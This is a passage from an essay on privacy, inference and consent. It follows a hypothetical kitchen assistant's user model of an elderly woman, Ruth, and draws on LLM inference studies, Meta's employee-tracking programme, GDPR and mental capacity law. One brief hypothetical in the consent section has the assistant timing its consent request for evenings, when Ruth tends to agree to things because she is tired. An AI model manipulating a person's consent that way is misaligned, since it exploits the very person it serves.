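*Privacy harms* uses Bayesian statistics to treat privacy as a matter of degree, depending on how much other people know. Suppose Helen initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her mother would rather see Joan, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the baking pattern is six times as likely when this is true as when it is false, the odds rise to 6 to 9, or 40 per cent. A plain sentence in a diary might raise the chance to 99 per cent. So Ruth loses some privacy through the oven, but much less than she would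 through the diary. If she doesn't bake on Sundays because Helen always brings a cake, Helen has moved towards a false belief. The log has then exposed nothing about Ruth, and her complaint would be that it misrepresents her.

Munch argues that a merely probable conclusion can still violate someone's privacy. He calls privacy about what others think probable "credal privacy", and finds that the main reasons for objecting to X-raying someone's safe also apply to some statistical inferences. This seems right, because people act on probabilities. An insurer can raise Ruth's premium because of an 80 per cent chance of illness, and a 40 per cent chance might be enough to spoil Helen's Sundays.

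The words "as surely" therefore make the second premise too strong. A weaker version is more plausible: an inference can infringe someone's claim when whoever draws it is trying to discover something they have reason to think she is keeping to herself. Whether the entry about Joan and Helen meets this test depends on what the developers designed the assistant to look for.

The third premise is easier to accept in Ruth's case. Rumbold and Wilson say that people can waive a right only on purpose, while Mainz replies that they sometimes communicate consent without meaning to. In *Privacy Rights Forfeiture* (2022), Hanin asks whether people can also forfeit privacy through carelessness, as when a couple have a loud row with the windows open. Ruth has not given up her right in any of these ways, because she doesn't know the user model exists and she isn't being careless with her privacy when she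 bakes scones.

### Can a belief wrong someone?

Some philosophers think that we can wrong people simply by what we believe about them. In *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, Basu (2021) calls this doxastic (belief-related) wronging and attributes it to the part that beliefs play in our relationships. Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder have used the example of a man with a history of alcoholism who comes home sober from a reception where another guest spilled wine on his sleeve. His wife smells the wine and concludes that he has been drinking. Her evidence is fairly good and she may never mention it, yet he could reasonably feel that she owes him an apology.

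Basu distinguishes doxastic wronging from moral encroachment, the doctrine that moral considerations affect whether a belief is justified. A believer in moral encroachment might say that the wife needed stronger evidence because so much was at stake. On the doxastic wronging view, the problem is what her belief does to the marriage.

The main objection is that people can't choose what to believe. Once Helen has noticed the cold oven, the thought may just come to her, and it is odd to say that she had a duty to prevent it. Many philosophers, including Mainz, also hold that even a racist thought violates nobody's rights until someone acts on it. A duty to disregard good evidence could also harm Ruth, if it kept Helen from realising that her mother was unhappy.

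Munch replies that if we have enough control over our beliefs, we may sometimes have a duty to suspend judgement about other people's private affairs. We also have a more modest duty not to investigate those affairs, which doesn't depend on controlling our beliefs. After seeing the oven, Helen can still decide not to search three months of kitchen logs for an explanation.

*Analogous Wrongs* (Schneider, 2024) compares privacy violations to discrimination, and proposes that a privacy violation consists in believing or knowing something about a person for illicit reasons. This approach might distinguish Joan inferring that Ruth wants company because Ruth keeps asking her to stay longer from a care company inferring that Ruth wants looking after because she is 82 and has dementia. The company's inference treats Ruth as an example of her age and diagnosis.

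The objection about control doesn't excuse the assistant's makers, because they chose what the software would try to infer and could have left out feelings about visitors. But Basu's reason for thinking that beliefs can wrong people doesn't transfer easily to software. The wife's suspicion can damage her marriage to the man with wine on his sleeve, but Ruth has no such relationship with a user model. If beliefs can wrong people, Ruth has more of a complaint against Helen, if Helen reads the entry and believes it, than against the assistant.

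### What friends and nurses notice

A rule against inferring what people want without asking would forbid much ordinary kindness, such as turning up the heating when someone is rubbing her hands, or filling a guest's glass before she asks. Failing to notice in such cases would be a fault. A nurse does her job badly, for example, if she takes a patient at his word when he says "I'm fine" while gripping the bed rail.

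Rumbold and Wilson's condition about what people would want to keep private partly explains this, since Ruth isn't hiding that she is cold. But the patient is trying to hide his pain, and the nurse should notice it anyway. If she infringes a claim of his by doing so, she has an excellent justification. Any objection to the assistant must therefore rest on a difference between what it does and what Joan or the nurse does.

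Scale is an obvious difference. According to Tech Policy Press, language models can use small cues in people's text to infer traits they never meant to share, and so profile people in large numbers. Those numbers alone don't make a conclusion about Ruth more intrusive or leave her worse off, but she is affected by how much of her own life the system covers. Joan is in the flat for about two hours a week, while the sensors run for all 168 hours.

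The assistant's records also last longer than a person's memory. Joan will have forgotten by next month that Ruth was short with her on the phone, but the assistant may still use it as evidence in two years. Nurses keep permanent records too, though, and few patients object, so permanence can't be the whole problem.

The purpose of the inference matters more. The host wants the guest to enjoy her evening, while a shop may want to know the most she would pay. The Straits Times' *AI can uncover others’ secrets. Can we resist judging and sharing?* (2026) reports that from 1 October, Maryland is due to ban food retailers from using personal data to charge people different prices. But good intentions are not enough, because Ruth may not want Helen to know about the scones even though Helen means well.

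A wrong guess about what someone wants can do more harm when the person guessing has power over them. If Joan wrongly decides that Ruth is tired of cooking, she might bring a casserole. If Helen decides the same thing, she might start looking at care homes. The nurse has power over her patient too, but he can see her, and he knows that watching him is her job.

He can also answer her. When Joan reaches for the thermostat, Ruth can say that she is warm enough, and Joan will stop. This chance to answer back seems to be the most important difference, because it limits the damage from the others. A person can correct a lasting record or challenge someone powerful, but only if she knows what the observer has concluded. Ruth had no such chance with the assistant's entry about supper until the reminders stopped, and she might not have noticed that they had.

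Asking Ruth about it wouldn't always solve the problem. If the assistant asked, "Do you prefer Joan's visits to Helen's?", it would intrude much more than it did by logging her oven use. Ruth might have to lie, or admit something she had hardly admitted to herself. A tactful friend would neither ask about a wish like this nor try to work it out, and developers could design an assistant to behave the same way.

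### Whose business is it?

The nurse may look closely at her patient because his pain is her business. The philosopher James Rachels argued in 1975 that whether a fact about us is somebody's business depends on our relationship with them. In examples of his that Munch recounts, a doctor is entitled to keep track of our health, and a banker is entitled to know what we have in the bank.

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which the privacy audit in the General User Model draws on, turns this idea into a method. To judge whether a flow of information fits the norms of its setting, we ask what type of information it is, who it is about, who sends and receives it, and on what terms, such as in confidence or for sale. On this theory, a flow that breaks those norms violates privacy, even if the information was already public.

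The table applies this to what the assistant might pass on about Ruth.

| Recipient | Probably fits the setting | Probably doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Helen | Ruth has had no hot meal for five days, sent because Ruth asked Helen to keep an eye on it | Ruth prefers Joan's visits |
| Her doctor | Ruth has stopped eating supper, told in confidence to help explain her dizziness | Ruth finds her daughter tiring, added in case it is useful |
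| An insurer | Ruth's own answers on an application form | Ruth has stopped eating supper, bought from the assistant's maker and used to set her premium |

The missed suppers are marked as appropriate to share with the doctor but not with the insurer. Labeling the fact only as sensitive or not sensitive would not capture this difference.

Much depends on what counts as the setting, or "context". In 2012 the Obama White House proposed that companies handle personal data in ways consistent with the context in which people provided it. Nissenbaum (2015) points out in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* that companies could read "context" as their own technology, industry or business model. If the context of Ruth's kitchen data were the maker's business model, a maker that built its business on selling such data to insurers would be respecting the context. Nissenbaum argues that "context"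 should mean a social domain. For Ruth, that would be family life or health care, whose norms are much older than the assistant.

Those norms don't settle every case. Nobody has had time to form firm expectations about kitchen assistants, and some established customs are bad. Many families discuss an elderly parent's habits without asking her, and Ruth might be right to resent it. People may also not know which norms matter to someone else. Rumbold and Wilson imagine an Orthodox Jewish woman in an English village whose neighbour passes round a photograph of her in her garden with her hair down. The neighbour may see nothing wrong with this, but the woman considers the picture deeply private.

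The theory also has to be extended somewhat to cover inference, because nobody sent the assistant the information that Ruth prefers Joan. One way is to treat a conclusion as a new type of information that has reached the company. Ruth let the company know when her oven was on, and it now also holds a statement about how she feels towards her daughter. We can judge this second flow of information separately.

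### What 18 people thought of conclusions about themselves

If privacy depends on people's expectations, it helps to know what those are. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, adapted the General User Model to read the exported ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users, then showed them what it had inferred about them and the messages behind each inference. In each of six categories, such as interests and relationships, participants picked the inference that stood out most, and the software added the most sensitive of the rest. Participants rated 215 inferences in all, on scales from 1 to 5.

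The 18 participants were mostly curious. Their average comfort rating was 3.97, and they judged 77 per cent of the inferences accurate. But 14 of them rated their comfort with at least one inference at 2 or less.

Among inferences they found intrusive, people were much less comfortable with those that surprised them (an average comfort rating of 1.74) than with those they expected (3.17). There were only 23 surprising ones and 12 expected ones, but a statistical model of all the ratings also linked surprise to discomfort separately from intrusiveness. After the software described one woman as possibly socially isolated, she objected that she had not expected it to be able to tell this from her conversations.

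Participants were uncomfortable with 22 inferences that they thought were wrong, but also with 15 that they thought were accurate. In one of the wrong ones, the software had treated a detail from a job advertisement that a participant had pasted in as a fact about the participant. The accurate ones included emotional matters, details connected with gender identity, and unpublished research. Participants also thought that 23 of the 166 accurate inferences were not useful for the system to know. One participant who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no need for it to remember anything about family.

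Comfort also fell sharply when the inference would go to anyone other than the AI company.

| Who would use the inference, and for what | Average comfort |
|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve later conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers, to choose which advertisements to show | 2.58 |
| Other companies' tools, to act for the user | 2.34 |

Contextual integrity predicts roughly this, and participants gave similar reasons, saying they had chosen to deal with the platform but not with the others. However, the questions always paired each recipient with one use, so we can't tell from the ratings whether people minded the advertisers themselves or the advertising. The type of information also mattered. Participants gave the platform 4.17 for inferences about their interests but only 3.11 for inferences about their relationships, which would include Ruth's feelings about Helen.

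These averages are a poor guide to how people in general would react. The participants were American volunteers, mostly young and very familiar with AI, and 15 of them used language models every day. People who hate the idea of being profiled are unlikely to upload their chat history to a profiling tool. Monteiro and colleagues therefore present the findings as exploratory, and note that their software's conclusions may differ from any that ChatGPT draws. Every participant also saw the conclusions and the evidence for them, so the ratings don't measure how people feel about inferences that a company keeps to itself.

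People can also feel comfortable with being observed and still be wronged by it. One participant was at ease with the platform's inferences but spoke of having "consented and signed away that violation". Another wanted to be able to tell the software when it was mistaken and had read too much into a single question. Ruth might well want to say the same about the scones, but she would first have to find out that the entry existed.

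## What would valid consent to being modelled require?

Suppose the company that makes Ruth's kitchen assistant asks for her permission. One morning the assistant's screen shows a message: "To give you a more personal service, we learn from how you use your kitchen. Do you agree?" Ruth has the capacity to make this decision, and she presses "Yes".

In medicine and research, consent is valid only if the person has the information that matters to her decision, understands it, and chooses voluntarily, without pressure or manipulation. Her consent covers only the specific things she agreed to, and she can withdraw it. Ruth's "Yes" is much weaker than a patient's consent to a hip replacement, which usually meets all these conditions because the surgeon can describe the operation and the patient can change his mind until the anaesthetic takes effect.

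### Agreeing to conclusions nobody has drawn yet

The message gives Ruth a rough idea of what the company collects but not of what it will conclude, which the company itself may not know. In *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014), Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum argue that analysts often discover what data can reveal only after collecting them, so people could not have been told beforehand. Whoever installed Ruth's motion sensors to detect falls may not have known that the log could also contain signs of how her dementia was progressing.

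Daniel Solove points out in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that people decide about one piece of data at a time, but revealing conclusions often come from combining several. If the assistant logs ten kinds of event, there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 ways to choose one or more of them to analyse. Adding the electricity meter raises this to 2,047. Most of these combinations would reveal nothing, but Ruth can't tell which ones would reveal something.

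A longer notice wouldn't help much. Barocas and Nissenbaum point out that a notice short enough to read leaves out details that matter, while one that includes them is too long for most people to read.

The company could reply that people validly consent to things they can't foresee. A patient with unexplained pain may agree to exploratory surgery, although neither he nor the surgeon knows what she will find. This is a fair reply, but the patient knows that she is looking for the cause of his pain and will use what she finds to treat him. Ruth could give similar consent if the company set similar limits. She might let the assistant draw any conclusion it likes about her meals, as long as it uses them only for reminders and grocery orders and shows them to nobody else. She would then know what could happen to her because of the conclusions, even though she couldn't predict them.

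Her "Yes" sets no such limits. She might accept a log of the fridge door but object to a report for Helen, and the message doesn't let her say so. Asking her about every new conclusion would exhaust her, and she would soon press "Yes" without reading. Instead, the company could ask her about a few subjects, such as meals, sleep, health and visitors, and who may learn about each.

### What 465 people learned from their phones

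A phone app needs permission to read someone's photos or contacts, but the request doesn't have to mention what the app could infer from them. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, tested what happens when people find out what can be inferred. In the study, 465 people in the United States installed their app, Priva-See, on their own phones for $15.

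The app asked for access to photos, calendar, contacts and location, and on iPhones, reminders. It picked ten photos, favouring screenshots and folders with names like "private", and uploaded them with the person's current location and up to 5,000 contacts and 5,000 calendar entries. One language model analysed the text and another the photos, with instructions to infer sensitive matters such as politics, relationships and diagnoses. A final step chose the five conclusions that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be right. The process took under three minutes on average.

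About a quarter of the conclusions concerned location, 17 per cent finances, 11 per cent relationships and 8.5 per cent medical conditions. Priva-See correctly inferred that one participant had ADHD and was taking the drug Concerta. It inferred from organisation names in a contact list that another was probably a Mormon. Only 9 per cent of the conclusions were about interests, so the study mostly measures how well software infers facts about people, which are easier to check than what they want.

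Participants rated 49 per cent of the conclusions as accurate, 17 per cent as somewhat accurate, and 31 per cent as somewhat or extremely inaccurate. Radway and colleagues compare this with an earlier finding that large data brokers placed people in the right age and gender group only 24 per cent of the time. The comparison favours Priva-See, because it could select which claims to make. One of its claims, that the user was a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income, is true of millions of people.

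A third of the errors that participants explained were wrong assumptions about income, often because the model treated anyone living in a wealthy area as wealthy. In 12 per cent, the model attached a fact to the wrong person. For example, it inferred that one participant had a personal connection to a horse after finding photos of their daughter beside one.

Before installing the app and again afterwards, participants rated how comfortable they would be giving a social media company access to each kind of data. Their comfort fell for photos, calendar, location and contacts. It fell most for photos and least for contacts, which they had already been reluctant to share. The drop was largest among people who had received accurate conclusions that made them uncomfortable. Fifty-two per cent said they would handle permissions differently in future, and 28 per cent said they wouldn't. Thirteen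 people said they would now be more comfortable sharing data.

This suggests that many people grant permissions without understanding what they are giving away. But there was no comparison group, participants could probably guess what worried the researchers, and nobody checked what they did with their phones later. The software also picked conclusions partly because they were sensitive, which gave participants a one-sided view, as a notice that mentions only benefits would.

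People were comfortable with 66 per cent of the conclusions they rated accurate, but with only 27 per cent of those they rated extremely inaccurate. One person whose income Priva-See had overestimated worried that the tax authorities or a burglar would make the same mistake. Someone might therefore reasonably agree to be modelled only if she can correct the model.

Radway and colleagues recommend that phones show people a preview of likely inferences before they grant access, and ask separately about reading data and inferring sensitive traits from them. Ruth's assistant could similarly show her a few real entries from her user model, including the one about supper, and then ask whether she wants it to continue. "You have toast most nights, so we stopped your supper reminders" is much easier to understand than "personalisation". But the preview would go out of date as software improves. *The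 Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) describes a system that infers more from a set of photos than earlier methods, including traits that people may not realise their photos reveal.

### When the employer is asking

Even someone who understands exactly what she is agreeing to may not be free to refuse. On 21 April 2026, Meta told staff about the Model Capability Initiative, a programme that would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on employees' work computers in the United States and take occasional snapshots of their screens. According to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), Meta said it was training AI agents to do office work and needed examples of how people really use things like dropdown menus. A spokesman said the company would not use the data to assess anyone's performance. But Meta was also planning to lay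 off a tenth of its workforce from May, which may have made employees reluctant to object.

Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees there was "no option to opt out" of tracking on a work laptop, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*. Meta could have hired contractors to produce the data, but *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports leaked audio in which chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that AI models learn from watching clever people, and that Meta's staff were on average significantly more intelligent than such contractors.

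More than 1,500 employees signed a petition against the programme. In June Meta responded by letting them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash* (Tolomia, 2026) lists who could get a full exemption: remote workers with limited bandwidth, people who regularly handled sensitive information, and people who couldn't easily keep their laptops plugged in. An employee therefore couldn't get a full exemption simply because she didn't want to train her own replacement.

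On 18 June Meta discovered that employees across the company could access the recorded data. Engineers issued a fix within four hours, but it failed. On 22 June an engineer warned that the databases were still open, and Meta then suspended the programme, according to Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach* (2026). TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026) reports that the exposed material included private conversations and information about performance. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

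In July, 26 employees sued Meta over the layoffs, alleging that it chose whom to dismiss partly by using keystroke and activity data (CBS News, *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs*, 2026). A court may reject the allegation, and the data could have come from other monitoring software. But employees could not check the company's promise about performance themselves.

By mid-September the petition had more than 1,800 signatures and the programme was still suspended, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta said taking part would be optional if the programme returned. It had not said whether it had used the data to train any models.

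Making the programme optional would be an improvement, but an employee asked to join during a round of layoffs might agree because she fears that refusing would look disloyal. The European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's data protection regulators, says that employees can rarely consent freely to their employer's use of their data. As an exception, its guidelines describe a film crew that wants to record in part of an office. The employer asks the people who sit there for consent and gives anyone who declines an equivalent desk elsewhere, with no penalty. Meta could come close to this if managers never learned who had declined and nobody's pay or prospects depended on their answer. It could also hire the contractors after all, since they would at least be applying for a job that consists of being recorded.

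Ruth has no employer, but she depends on Helen. Suppose Helen says she couldn't cope with her mother living alone without the fall sensors. If that is true, Ruth faces a hard choice, but Helen hasn't forced her by telling her so. It would be different if Helen hinted at a care home to get Ruth to accept the user model as well, since protecting Ruth from falls doesn't require an inference about toast. The assistant could also pressure Ruth in a way that Helen couldn't. If it has learned that she agrees to most things when tired, it could wait until the evening to ask.

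### Taking permission back

Suppose Ruth changes her mind in the spring. If her user model is a list of sentences, as in the General User Model, the company can delete the list. Deleting only part of it is harder. A sentence about her evenings may combine evidence from the oven, which she no longer wants the assistant to log, and the kettle, which she doesn't mind. The software would have to rewrite the sentence using only the remaining evidence.

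The company may also have used her data to train a model that serves all its customers. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model slightly after each batch of examples, and each adjustment depends on the ones before. Ruth's evenings may have changed millions of numbers by tiny amounts, and none of those numbers reflects her data alone. The surest way to remove her influence is to retrain the model without her data, which is expensive if customers leave every week.

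Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that requires less retraining in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). A company splits its training data into, say, 20 groups, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers. If all Ruth's data are in one group, removing them means retraining one model on a twentieth of the data. But the company has to plan for this from the start, and models trained on less data can be less accurate. Other methods adjust a finished model to reduce the influence of particular examples, but it is hard to prove that no influence remains.

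A privacy measure can also make it impossible for people to withdraw their data. Allwork.Space's *Meta’s AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says that Meta planned to separate the recorded data from employees' identities. Meta told staff that it therefore couldn't look up or delete any individual's data.

Withdrawal can still work. In 2021, a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete the face recognition models it had built with its users' photos. When a company can't promise a similar deletion, it should say so before asking for consent, and let customers have a user model without contributing to the shared one. Customers who withdraw also shouldn't lose more than necessary. If turning off the user model also turned off the fall sensors, Ruth might keep both only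 because she is afraid of falling.

### Joan, the care worker and the contact list

The assistant could tell Joan that it records her Thursday visits, but her only way to refuse would be to stop visiting her friend. Meta gave workers outside the United States a similar choice. Allwork.Space reports that the company warned them the software would capture any messages they sent to American staff who were using it. They could avoid this only by not writing to those colleagues.

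Ruth could instead press a button to pause the log when Joan arrives. This would make Ruth only slightly less safe, since Joan could call for help if Ruth fell. If Ruth forgets to press it, the software could mark the afternoon as a visit and infer nothing from it about either of them. Joan would still have passed a motion sensor without agreeing to it, but with few consequences.

Suppose a care worker called Amina starts coming in the mornings. Ruth has good reason to want a record of whether Amina turned up, because missed visits could put Ruth at risk. If the agency tells Amina about the record and uses it only to check for missed visits, keeping it seems acceptable even without her consent, which her employer could pressure her to give anyway. Inferring from the taps and doors that Amina is slow or unhappy in her job seems harder to justify, because Ruth doesn't need to know this and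 the agency might use it against Amina.

Portable devices extend the problem beyond the home. *Tech Companies Are Trying to Shift the Entire Concept of Privacy (Again)* (Klosowski, 2026) describes smart glasses that can record whatever the wearer looks at, and watches and other devices that can record or summarise the wearer's day. The owners choose to buy these devices, but the people they talk to may not know the devices are on.

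Software can also draw conclusions about people who are nowhere near the device. Priva-See required each participant to share at least 30 contacts, so it received at least 13,950 entries, many of them about people who had not consented. Nearly a quarter of its conclusions concerned "the user or someone close to them". One participant was uncomfortable with a conclusion about addiction recovery because it might expose people they knew who were in recovery. The researchers deleted the data afterwards and acknowledge that sharing affects a user's social circle, but their ethics statement does not include the people in the contact lists among the main groups the study affects.

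Barocas and Nissenbaum describe another way around a person's refusal, which they call the "tyranny of the minority". Suppose Ruth declines to contribute to the shared model, but 2,000 other customers agree. The company finds that 80 per cent of those who stop using their ovens later accept delivered meals. If it knows that Ruth has stopped using her oven, it can predict that she will probably accept them too, even though her refusal kept her data out of the training set. To prevent that, she would need a say over which predictions the company makes about her, as well as over what it learns from her.

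### When nobody wants to ask every time

Companies often prefer to include everyone and let people opt out, because this is less trouble. But people tend to keep the default. Workers, for example, mostly stay in whichever pension arrangement their employer starts them in. The number who opt out is therefore poor evidence of how many would have agreed. If Ruth never opens the settings menu, she may not know there is anything to opt out of.

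A. John Simmons's *Tacit Consent and Political Obligation* (1976) sets out when silence can count as consent. Its example is a meeting whose chairman announces a new time and asks for objections. The people present know that he is asking and how long they have to answer, and they can object easily and without much harm to themselves. If nobody speaks, they have consented. Ruth's silence doesn't meet these conditions, though defenders of opting out may call it tacit consent. The setting is buried in a menu, so she doesn't know that anyone has asked her anything. Meta's employees knew about the programme, but until June they had no way to object that would stop the recording.

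Hypothetical consent is the consent someone would have given if asked. People invoke it to justify treating an unconscious patient in an emergency, when nobody can ask him and delay could kill him. But Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is "not simply a pale form of an actual contract" because it isn't a contract at all. The patient's need, together with whatever doctors know about his wishes, justifies the treatment. The assistant doesn't have the emergency doctor's reasons for acting without consent, because it can ask Ruth at breakfast and waiting until then wouldn't endanger her life.

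Biobanks, which store tissue for research, often rely on broad consent. Donors can't know which studies will use their samples, so they agree to a type of research and let an ethics committee review each project. Ruth could reasonably agree to "conclusions that help run my kitchen" on similar terms. But much of the donors' protection comes from the committee's review, and companies that sell kitchen assistants rarely have anyone independent to review what their software infers.

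Continuing consent would suit Ruth better. Every few months the assistant could show her what it has concluded, including anything on a new subject, and ask whether to keep it. If she ignores the question, it could go back to using only the sensors and reminders she has already accepted. She might find this tedious, but checking a few entries is much less work than reading a privacy policy, and it lets her notice mistakes.

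Solove went further in *Murky Consent* (2024), arguing that most consent to the use of personal data is largely a fiction. He would let consent authorise only limited uses, and give companies duties that still apply after people click "agree", including a duty of loyalty. This seems right for a user model. Ruth's permission should allow some inferences, but the company should still be accountable for bad ones.

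### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. People must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Britain's own version sets the same basic standard. Ruth's "Yes" to a vague message would probably not meet that standard, but the company may not need her consent.

Consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data. The others are a contract, a legal duty, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the legitimate interests of the company or another party. To rely on its legitimate interests, a company has to show that it needs the data and that the person's interests and rights don't outweigh its reasons, and the person can object. The company could probably defend an ordinary grocery reminder this way, but it would struggle to show that it needs to know whom Ruth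 likes best.

Health data need a further justification, such as explicit consent or providing care under suitable safeguards. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data that reveal sensitive facts only indirectly can also get this stronger protection. An estimate of Ruth's dementia drawn from her kitchen log would almost certainly qualify, although a single record of the kettle boiling might not.

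Inferences about a person can be personal data even when they are opinions. The same court ruled in 2017 that an examiner's comments on a trainee accountant's script were the trainee's personal data. Ruth could therefore ask for a copy of her user model. Correcting it might be harder, because she would have to show that an opinion about what she prefers is inaccurate. Her right to move her data to another company would probably not cover the model, because regulators interpret that right as covering data she provides or generates, but not what a company infers.

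The GDPR also restricts using data for new purposes. Kleanthi Sardeli, of the privacy group NOYB, argued in Allwork.Space that feeding a European employee's work messages into an AI model is incompatible with the reason for collecting them. Meta told the Irish regulator that European employees' data did not fall within the tool's primary purpose.

The EU's AI Act adds a narrower rule, which since February 2025 has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices or the way someone types. For example, an employer may not use software that detects frustration from an employee's typing rhythm. The ban doesn't cover inferences about preferences as such, and it wouldn't stop the manager who estimates a worker's morale from his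 calendar and login times, although the GDPR would still apply.

Lawmakers have also been making it easier to use data without consent. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection changes took effect in February 2026, lists purposes for which an organisation no longer has to weigh its interests against the person's. One is safeguarding vulnerable people, which might cover some monitoring for falls but probably not a record of what Ruth likes for supper. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed stating in the GDPR that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI systems. Companies would still have to weigh those interests against the person's, and people would have an unconditional right to object.

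Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that the law regulates data collection more closely than the inferences companies draw from the data. They propose a right covering "high-risk" inferences, which invade privacy or damage reputations, and are hard to verify but used in important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the company's purpose, and whether the data and method are reliable. The person could challenge the inference afterwards.

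An inference about Ruth's feelings for Helen would fail on relevance alone, since the assistant doesn't need it to order groceries. The company would have to show that the inference was relevant before drawing it, whether or not Ruth had foreseen it or pressed "Yes". But much of the proposal depends on how "high-risk" is interpreted. A company could easily treat a preference for late snacks as trivial, although Ruth lost her supper reminders because of that entry.

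## What changes when the person cannot consent?

When the assistant asked Ruth on screen to agree, the law presumed that she could decide for herself. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes this of everyone aged 16 or over. Anyone who wants to decide for Ruth has to show that she can't make the particular decision. Her diagnosis alone doesn't show this, and a choice that Helen thinks foolish doesn't either, because the Act leaves people free to make unwise decisions. Helen would also have to take all practicable steps to help Ruth decide before concluding that she couldn't.

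### Tea and a data contract

Under the Act, people can make a decision if they can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate their choice. They lack capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do one or more of these. Retaining the information for a short time can be enough.

Suppose the company offers Ruth a free year of the service if she lets it share her kitchen data with an insurer and two research firms for five years.

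| Ability | A third cup of tea | The data-sharing contract |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | Ruth knows that it may keep her awake | She follows that the company records her kitchen, but not that an insurer could estimate her health from it |
| Retain | She remembers this until the kettle boils | She has forgotten the insurer by the time Helen gets to the research firms |
| Use or weigh | She decides that she would rather have the tea | She can't compare a free year with a risk she no longer has in mind |
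| Communicate | She holds out her cup | She says "yes", quite clearly |

Ruth has the capacity to decide about the tea but, on this evidence, not about the contract, although she gives a clear answer to both. Helen should still try again in the morning, with a one-page version of the contract and a card for each company that would get the data. If Ruth can then follow the contract for long enough to decide, the decision is hers.

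The cause of the difficulty matters too. Many people with excellent memories couldn't say what an insurer might learn from an oven log. If the only reason Ruth can't understand the contract is that it would confuse anyone, she doesn't lack capacity under the Act, and the company should write a clearer one.

### Assent, dissent and somebody else's signature

A few years from now, when Ruth can no longer make decisions about monitoring, she might smile at a technician who comes to fit a new sensor and hold his ladder. This would be assent, meaning acceptance by someone who may lack capacity. It couldn't authorise the sensor as consent could, because she may think he is mending the light. But it would be some evidence that the visit doesn't distress her, and it could reasonably settle a choice between two acceptable options, such as which wall to use.

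Dissent, or refusal, takes less understanding than consent. Ruth would need to know what a wristband records before she could consent to it, but she can hate wearing it without knowing that. How much her dissent should count depends on why someone wants to go ahead. A nurse may sometimes have to clean an infected wound while the patient pushes her away. The Act is much stricter about research. Researchers may do nothing to which a participant without capacity appears to object, unless it is meant to protect him from harm or relieve pain or discomfort. A company that wants to use Ruth's kitchen log to improve its product is more like the researcher than the nurse, so her dissent should be enough to stop it.

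A surrogate is a person who decides for someone who lacks capacity. Helen isn't automatically Ruth's surrogate, because in England and Wales being next of kin gives her no general power to consent for her mother. She would need a lasting power of attorney, which Ruth can grant only while she has the capacity to do so, or an appointment by the Court of Protection. Even if Helen has neither, carers can still help Ruth wash and eat. The Act protects them from liability if they reasonably believe that Ruth lacks capacity and that what they do is in her best interests.

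A surrogate's permission can justify less than the person's own. Ruth could once have traded her privacy for a free year of reminders simply because she felt like it, but Helen can't make the trade for her on that basis, because a surrogate's decision has to meet a standard.

### Three standards for Helen

Under the best interests rule in English law, a decision should serve the person's overall good, and her wishes are one part of that. If Helen had to decide whether to keep the kitchen assistant, she would consider Ruth's safety, comfort, past and present wishes, and the beliefs and values that would probably influence Ruth if she could decide for herself.

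The usual objection is that this lets other people impose their own idea of a good life. A relative who values safety can nearly always conclude that the safest arrangement is best. Defenders reply by citing *Aintree v James* (2013), in which Lady Hale said that the purpose of the test was "to consider matters from the patient's point of view". But the Act doesn't say how much the person's wishes should count, so the strength of this reply depends on who applies the test. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed in 2017 that those wishes should get particular weight, but Parliament left this out of the reform it passed in 2019.

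Under substituted judgment, a rule many American courts use, a surrogate should choose what the person would have chosen. Helen would ask what Ruth would have said about the assistant, even if Helen thinks that answer unwise. But relatives often don't know what the person would have chosen. David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006) and found that surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment choices 68 per cent of the time. Supporters can answer that a relative who tries to predict the person's choice and is wrong a third of the time may still do better than one who asks a different question. Some patients also want their family to decide, even if the family gets it wrong. Substituted judgment helps Ruth, who has told Helen a good deal over the years, but not someone who has had a profound learning disability since birth and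 has never been able to make a choice of this kind.

The third standard comes from the UN committee that monitors the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. Its General Comment No. 1 (2014) says that when significant efforts fail to establish what an adult wants, the "best interpretation of will and preferences" must replace best interests. Helen would act on the most plausible reading of what Ruth wants, based on what Ruth has said, how she has lived and how she behaves now. The committee also rejects the use of capacity tests to deny anyone the legal power to decide. Under its approach, Ruth would get support with the contract, whereas English law would find her unable to sign it. The United Kingdom has ratified the Convention, but the committee's comments don't bind its courts.

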